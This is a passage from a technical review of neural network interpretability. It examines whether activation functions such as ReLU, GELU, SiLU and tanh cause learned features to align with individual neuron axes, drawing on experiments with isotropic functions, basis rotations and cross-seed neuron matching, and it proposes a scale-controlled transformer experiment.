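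Kong and colleagues also replaced the positive side of SiLU with a straight line in the selected neurons, which hardly changed performance. When they flipped the sign of the negative outputs of 2% of neurons, perplexity rose from 6.5 to 2,277. These neurons therefore seem to depend much more on the details of SiLU's negative side than on its curvature above zero.

### Gated models

Llama, Mistral and Qwen all use gated layers, which multiply the SiLU output by a second linear function. The nonlinear share of SiLU doesn't account for this multiplication. Setting a gate to zero also removes the second function's contribution, so part of the damage that Kong and colleagues observed may come from the lost product.

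*GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026) describes a neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B, a model with SiLU gates, whose output weights promote the word "again". On 17% of tokens, the gate and the second term are both negative, so their product is positive. The strongest of these cases often occur where "again" is a likely next word, for example after "once". If the gate used ReLU, the neuron would output zero in all these cases.

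Gerstner and Schütze's dataset could partly fill the gap in pre-activation statistics. For every neuron in OLMo-7B, it records how often each combination of signs occurs over about 20 million tokens, and the average gate value for each. Weighting these averages by frequency gives the neuron's mean pre-activation. The spread between the averages also gives a lower limit on the standard deviation of the pre-activation, but calculating the full value also requires the spread within each combination.

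For gated layers, a quadratic replacement would be more informative than a linear one, because it could reproduce the product of two linear functions. Belrose and Rigg derive formulas for the best quadratic fit to gated layers with Gaussian inputs and suggest applying their method to transformers. The size of the fit is an obstacle, because a general quadratic map with 2,560 inputs and outputs has about 8.4 billion quadratic coefficients, three times the number of parameters in Pythia-2.8B.

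### Estimating the effect for each neuron

A layer average can hide a small group of neurons with much stronger nonlinearity. Suppose 99 of every 100 neurons in a GELU layer have Gaussian pre-activations with mean zero and standard deviation 0.3, and the other is the rare detector described at the start. The average nonlinear share is 9.1%, only slightly above the 8.8% for the ordinary neurons, but the detector has about 16 times as much nonlinear variance as each of them. Gurnee and colleagues found that universal neurons have large combined input and output weights. If the detector's output weights are also large, its effect on the model differs even more from that of the ordinary neurons.

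The preference for neuron axes should therefore be estimated separately for each neuron. One can first rank the neurons, using little compute, by multiplying each neuron's nonlinear variance by the squared length of its output weights. For the highest-ranked neurons, one can then replace the activation function with its best straight-line fit, one neuron at a time, and record the change in loss on every token. In a gated layer, this replacement should apply only to the gate, so the result will not include any preference for the axes that comes from the multiplication.

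## Testing the effect by replacing or rotating the activation function

Measurements on a trained model can't show what the model would have learned with a different activation function. That takes an intervention, and researchers have tried three:

- **Moving the basis.** Apply the same function along different directions and train again. If the activations follow, the function determines their orientation.
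- **Removing the direction dependence.** Train with a similar function that treats all directions alike. If the activations no longer line up with the axes, the alignment depended on the elementwise form.
- **Removing the function, or rotating the features in front of it.** This shows whether the neuron axes matter at that point in a network, but a rotation applied after training can't show which directions training would otherwise have chosen.

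### Applying tanh along other directions

To apply tanh along the columns of an orthogonal matrix O, rotate the pre-activations into that basis, apply tanh to each entry and rotate back:

f_O(z) = O tanh(Oᵀz).

Bird (2025), in *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, trained small autoencoders with functions of this kind on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR (small photographs). To find where the activations lay, Bird turned a cone through a full circle in the plane spanned by each pair of the function's basis directions, and recorded the fraction of activation vectors inside the cone at each angle. A vector is inside the cone if the cosine of its angle to the cone's centre is at least ε, so at ε = 0.9 the cone reaches 26 degrees to each side. If activations gather around the basis directions, the fraction peaks every 90 degrees.

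In an MNIST autoencoder with 24 hidden neurons, the fraction of vectors inside the cone was very low before training. After training, it peaked at the directions along which tanh acted. By direct calculation, a cone of this width would contain only about one in two billion vectors if their directions were spread evenly in 24 dimensions, so the peaks aren't due to chance. In a 10-neuron network, Bird repeated the measurement with the neuron axes and with a random basis. Neither gave regular peaks, although the neuron axes gave one small peak.

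Bird measured a layer with no activation function before it, so the limited range of tanh couldn't have squeezed the activations into clusters directly. Training must have formed the clusters through the encoder's weights.

However, part of this result follows from algebra. A network that uses f_O computes

A f_O(Wx + b) = (AO) tanh(OᵀWx + Oᵀb),

which is an ordinary tanh network with rotated weights. If the starting weights are independent Gaussian variables and the biases start at zero, the rotated weights are equally likely as a starting point. Gradient descent with momentum also takes the same steps in both descriptions. Every training run with the moved basis therefore has an equally likely ordinary counterpart, with the same activations apart from the rotation. Any clusters have to move with the basis. What the experiment establishes is that clusters form at all, and that nothing else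 in the set-up ties them to the neuron axes.

The algebra doesn't cover Bird's more unusual functions, which use more or fewer directions than an ordinary set of axes. The directions of these functions affect where activations cluster, but the clusters don't always form near them. With 25 evenly spaced directions in 24 dimensions, activations clustered between the directions in the small autoencoders and near them in the larger ones. Activations also clustered near the directions when there were 40 in 10 dimensions, and between them when there were 96 in 24 dimensions.

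### Replacing tanh with an isotropic version

Moving the basis leaves the function just as dependent on direction as before. Bird (2025), in *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions*, compared ordinary tanh with an isotropic version that has no special directions:

ordinary: f(z) = (tanh z₁, …, tanh zₙ)
isotropic: f(z) = tanh(‖z‖) z/‖z‖.

Isotropic tanh shortens the whole vector and keeps its direction. It gives the same result as ordinary tanh for a vector on a neuron axis, so both turn (1, 0) into (0.762, 0). They differ off the axes, where ordinary tanh turns (1, 1) into (0.762, 0.762) and isotropic tanh turns it into (0.628, 0.628).

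Bird's autoencoders compressed each image to between 12 and 32 numbers, passed these through up to three hidden blocks and reconstructed the image. Bird chose components with no preferred directions, except for the activation function. Most plots show five networks for each activation function, at intervals over 125 passes through the training data.

To display the activations, Bird projected them onto the plane of each pair of neuron axes, kept those that retained more than 75% of their length, and overlaid all the planes. Unlike the rotating cone, this method preserves each vector's length as well as its direction.

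With ordinary tanh, the activations formed narrow beams during training, often along the neuron axes and sometimes along the diagonals between them. With isotropic tanh, the activations usually spread smoothly around the centre. Some deeper isotropic networks also formed clusters, generally not along the axes, which the data or the task may have produced.

In the 18-neuron networks, the number of projected points that passed the 75% threshold rose from about 2,000 to about 200,000 with ordinary tanh, and stayed near 2,000 with the isotropic version. Bird takes the increase to mean that a great majority of activations joined the beams. The count doesn't establish this, because a vector near one axis is counted in all 17 planes that contain that axis. The 200,000 points could therefore come from about 12,000 images, roughly a quarter of CIFAR's 50,000 training images.

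The repeated counting can also create false structure. When Bird applied the method to random Gaussian vectors, which have no preferred directions, faint excesses and gaps appeared near the axes. Image data caused a stronger artefact along the diagonals, because images with pixel values between 0 and 1 all lie in similar directions from the origin. Rescaling each pixel to mean zero and variance one removed most of that artefact. The beams in the ordinary tanh networks appeared with and without rescaling and sharpened during training, which neither artefact explains.

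The design also doesn't control for how strongly the two functions compress their inputs. If all 18 pre-activations equal 1, ordinary tanh returns 0.762 for each neuron and isotropic tanh returns only 0.236. The comparison therefore changes the strength of the nonlinearity as well as its dependence on direction. The leaky ReLU experiments described below make this a less likely explanation for the clusters, because the two functions in those experiments differ in other ways. A better control would match the nonlinear share of the two functions on the activations that the networks produce.

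### How training could move activations

Bird also derives how one training step changes a layer's pre-activations. Let x be the layer's input, g the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation function's output, J the matrix of the function's slopes and η the learning rate. To first order, the change is

−η(‖x‖² + 1) Jᵀg.

Only J depends on the activation function. For ordinary tanh, J multiplies each neuron's entry of g by the slope of tanh at that neuron. For isotropic tanh, how much J scales g depends only on the length of z and the angle between z and g.

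For example, suppose there are two neurons and the gradient pushes a vector of length 2 at a right angle to its current direction. With ordinary tanh, J multiplies the push by 1 if the vector lies on an axis, because the other neuron is at zero, where tanh has slope 1. If the vector lies on the diagonal, the factor is 0.21. With isotropic tanh, the factor is 0.48 in both cases.

Ordinary tanh therefore makes training steps depend on direction. Random sideways pushes would leave more vectors near the diagonals, where they move least, but many of Bird's tanh networks favoured the axes. The formula shows how a preference for certain directions can arise, but it doesn't predict which directions a network will favour.

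### Leaky ReLU favoured a diagonal

The experiment among these that is most relevant to ReLU, GELU and SiLU used leaky ReLU, which keeps positive inputs and multiplies negative ones by a small constant, here 0.01. Bird compared it with an isotropic version that multiplies vectors shorter than 1 by 0.01 and subtracts 0.99 from the length of longer ones. Ordinary leaky ReLU again produced narrow beams, while the isotropic version gave smoother distributions.

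However, in the first hidden layer these beams mostly lay along a single diagonal, where the neurons have equal values, and rarely along the neuron axes. The experiment therefore shows that an elementwise function can organise activations relative to the axes, but it isn't evidence that leaky ReLU gives each feature its own neuron.

Bird's explanation is that leaky ReLU leaves a vector unchanged only if all its entries are positive. For 18 neurons, such vectors occupy one of the 262,144 regions defined by the signs of the entries. Training may place activations along the diagonal so that they cross into and out of this region.

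Bird also made versions of leaky ReLU that treat positive and negative inputs symmetrically, as tanh does. These produced beams mainly along the neuron axes, although one version also produced beams about 25 degrees away. Sign symmetry therefore seems to matter more than whether the function levels off like tanh. Bird didn't test GELU or SiLU, but they also lack this symmetry, so by Bird's reasoning they should behave more like ordinary leaky ReLU than like tanh.

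### Reconstruction error and the limits of the evidence

On rescaled CIFAR images, isotropic tanh had lower reconstruction error than ordinary tanh at every width and depth that Bird tested, and isotropic leaky ReLU networks also did better than ordinary ones. The results were less consistent without rescaling. In one network with 32 neurons per layer, ordinary tanh on unscaled images had the lowest error of all. Bird calls the link between clustering and higher error preliminary.

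A network that only compresses and reconstructs images can do well with nearly linear layers, so the error may depend on how easily training finds weights that make each activation function nearly linear, rather than on the clusters. Testing this would require comparing networks that use the same activation function but cluster to different degrees.

The evidence also comes from small networks, and from plots that one author, Bird, judged mostly by eye. In 2026 work on isotropic functions, Bird uses their freedom to rotate to change the number of neurons during training. A singular value decomposition splits a weight matrix into two rotations and a list of scaling factors. In an isotropic network, the neighbouring layers can absorb both rotations, which leaves one connection per neuron in the middle layer. Bird can then remove neurons with small scaling factors or add inactive ones. This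 works because the activation function does not favour particular neuron axes, but the method is not an independent test of the clustering.

### Removing ReLU from a residual output

In an older experiment, Godfrey and colleagues tested interpretability instead of clustering. They used ResNet-50, an image classifier built from blocks that each add their result to their input. The standard version applies a ReLU after each addition. They scored the network's units with network dissection, which checks whether the places where a unit responds most strongly match regions that people have labelled with a concept, such as grass or a wheel.

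Rotating the basis lowered the fraction of interpretable units in the standard ResNet-50, but not in a modified ResNet-50 without the ReLU after the residual addition, or in ConvNeXt, another image classifier that has no activation function at that point. This is expected if features line up with neurons only where an elementwise function acts on them.

The modified ResNet-50 is the better comparison, because ConvNeXt differs from the standard network in many other ways. But the modified ResNet-50 still has ReLU inside its blocks, so the result concerns only one location in the network. Network dissection also measures agreement with a list of human concepts, so a feature outside the list would not affect the score.

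### Rotating trained layers

Godfrey and colleagues had also rotated single layers of a small image classifier and retrained the layers after them. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, repeated this test and extended it to several layers at once. They rotated the first layer's pre-activations at random, froze that layer and retrained the rest, then did the same to the second layer and so on through the network.

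Retraining couldn't undo the effect of the rotations. Accuracy fell about as much as it did when the frozen layers had random, untrained weights, and the damage was greater in later layers. In this test, a random rotation before ReLU therefore removed most of the benefit of training those layers.

Brown and colleagues next asked whether networks trained from different random seeds learn the same neurons. They paired the neurons of two networks one to one to maximize the average correlation between their activations. This average hardly changed as they made a ResNet up to 32 times wider. Except in the narrowest networks, neurons matched less closely between two trained networks than between two untrained ones. So although a trained network depends on its own basis, many different sets of neurons seem to perform equally well.

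Early layers appear to influence which features later neurons represent. When Brown and colleagues copied the first two blocks from one network into another, froze them and trained the rest from a new random start, the later neurons in the two networks matched much better. This held for ConvNeXt models and vision transformers.

*Soft Matching Distance* (Khosla and Williams, 2023) used a different comparison and found that networks from different seeds matched better in the neuron basis than after a rotation. The two findings are compatible because neurons can match imperfectly and still match better than arbitrary directions do. Yamins and Nayebi's theorem also guarantees matches only for the neurons that the task requires.

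### Other sources of axis preference

Parts of training unrelated to the activation function can also favour the neuron axes. Brown and colleagues cite evidence from Dettmers and colleagues (2022) of unusually large features along coordinate axes in the residual stream of transformers, where no elementwise activation function acts directly. An experiment on activation functions therefore has to control for other causes.

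| Possible cause | How it distinguishes the axes | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Per-coordinate optimisers, such as Adam | They scale each weight's step by that weight's own past gradients | Gradient descent with momentum |
| Dropout | It sets randomly chosen neurons to zero during training | Train without dropout |
| One-hot outputs | They give each class its own output coordinate | Reconstruct the input instead |
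| Activity penalties | A penalty on absolute values is 41% higher at 45 degrees than on an axis | No penalty |
| Initialisation | Independent uniform weights reach further towards the corners of a cube | Gaussian weights, with biases at zero |

Bird chose momentum, Gaussian weights, reconstruction and no regularisation for these reasons. Penalising squared activity instead of absolute values isn't always a sufficient control, because the squared penalty still favours the axes if activities must be nonnegative.

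Dropout can work against axis-aligned storage. Suppose it removes each neuron with probability q and multiplies the others by 1/(1−q). If a feature of strength a lies along a unit direction u, and the readout uses the same direction, the variance that dropout adds to the feature's own reading is

a² · q/(1−q) · Σᵢ uᵢ⁴.

Spreading the feature evenly over 100 neurons makes the squared error that dropout causes in its reading 100 times smaller than storing it on one. But the total squared error over all orthogonal readings is a²q/(1−q) in both cases, where a is the feature's size and q is the dropout probability, because spreading the feature moves the rest of the error into the readings of other features. Whether dropout favours spreading therefore depends on how much those other errors matter to the task.

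One-hot outputs can pull activations into one cluster per class. But there is usually a learned matrix between the hidden layer and the outputs, and it can compensate for a rotation of the activations, so the outputs alone can't determine whether the clusters lie on neuron axes.

Moving the activation function to a different basis can separate several causes of alignment at once. An optimiser such as Adam still acts on individual weights, so alignment caused by Adam should stay with the original coordinates, while alignment caused by the function should move to the new basis. This makes the test more informative with Adam than in Bird's experiments, where the algebra already determined that any clusters would follow the function.

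### Why a cluster near an axis isn't necessarily a feature

An activation vector combines every feature present in an input, so its direction can differ from that of each feature. Suppose two independent features are always present, with values uniform between 0 and 1, and each has its own neuron. Then 42% of the activation vectors lie within 15 degrees of the diagonal, and 27% lie within 15 degrees of either axis. The activations are therefore densest between the axes, even though each feature lies exactly on one. If the features were sparse, the activations would cluster along the axes, because most inputs containing any feature would contain only one.

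Activations can also cluster around an axis that doesn't represent a useful feature. In some planes of Bird's 24-neuron network, the share of the dataset inside the cone varied by about 90 percentage points. If nine in ten images produce a vector close to the same axis, the neuron for that axis responds strongly to almost every image. It may carry something that most images share, such as the dark background of the digits.

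To find out what individual directions might represent, Bird examined how they responded to different classes of image. In a CIFAR autoencoder, one direction had negative values for ships and aeroplanes and positive values for frogs, horses and deer. Bird interpreted it as a detector of scenes without sky or water. Another direction seemed to respond to eyes or similar round shapes.

These examples suggest that some directions carry recognisable properties, but Bird picked them by hand and inferred their meaning from class averages. Other neurons showed no such variation between classes. Bird concludes that some neurons in the network have a recognisable meaning, but that the evidence doesn't establish this for the whole layer. A stronger test would change the suspected property in an image while keeping the rest fixed, and check whether the neuron's value changes as predicted.

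### Comparing ReLU, GELU and SiLU at the same input scale

None of these experiments varies the input scale, although calculations predict that it largely determines how strongly GELU and SiLU favour the neuron axes. This could be tested by training the same transformer with ReLU, GELU and SiLU at several fixed input scales and measuring how closely the features align with the axes in each case.

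The MLPs should be ungated, because the multiplication in a gated layer distinguishes the neuron axes by itself. To fix the scale, one could divide each token's vector of pre-activations by its root mean square, giving a vector ẑ, and compute

h = f(sẑ)/s.

Dividing the whole vector by one number treats all directions alike, whereas normalising each neuron separately would add another preference for the axes. A single divisor sets the layer's average scale but not each neuron's mean and spread, so researchers still need to record these.

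As calculated earlier for Gaussian inputs, GELU and SiLU are almost linear at s = 0.1 but have nonlinear shares comparable to ReLU's at s = 1. ReLU networks are a control because ReLU(sẑ)/s equals ReLU(ẑ) at every scale, so their alignment should differ only by random variation between runs. If the activation function causes the alignment, GELU and SiLU networks should show little of it at s = 0.1 and more at s = 1. If they align equally well at every scale, the optimiser or another part of training is the more likely cause.

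For each function and scale, some networks should apply the function along randomly rotated directions, to distinguish alignment with those directions from alignment with the coordinate axes. The experiment also needs several random seeds, because Brown and colleagues found that networks differing only in seed learn different neurons.

Measuring alignment requires finding feature directions without assuming that they lie on neurons. One option is to rotate the pre-activations at random, so that the fitting method can't favour the neuron axes, and then fit linear probes that predict a labelled property from them. After undoing the rotation, one can calculate Σᵢ uᵢ⁴ for each probe's unit direction u in the basis where the activation function acts. This sum is 1 for a feature on a single neuron and averages 3/(n+2) for random directions in a layer of n neurons, or about 0.001 when n is 3,072.

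A smaller version could use the absolute-value task of Elhage and colleagues, where the features are known in advance, so no probes are needed. Fixing s would stop the network from enlarging its input weights to recover ReLU-like behaviour. Repeating the runs with s free to change would show whether training increases the scale when the task requires more curvature, and whether alignment increases with it.
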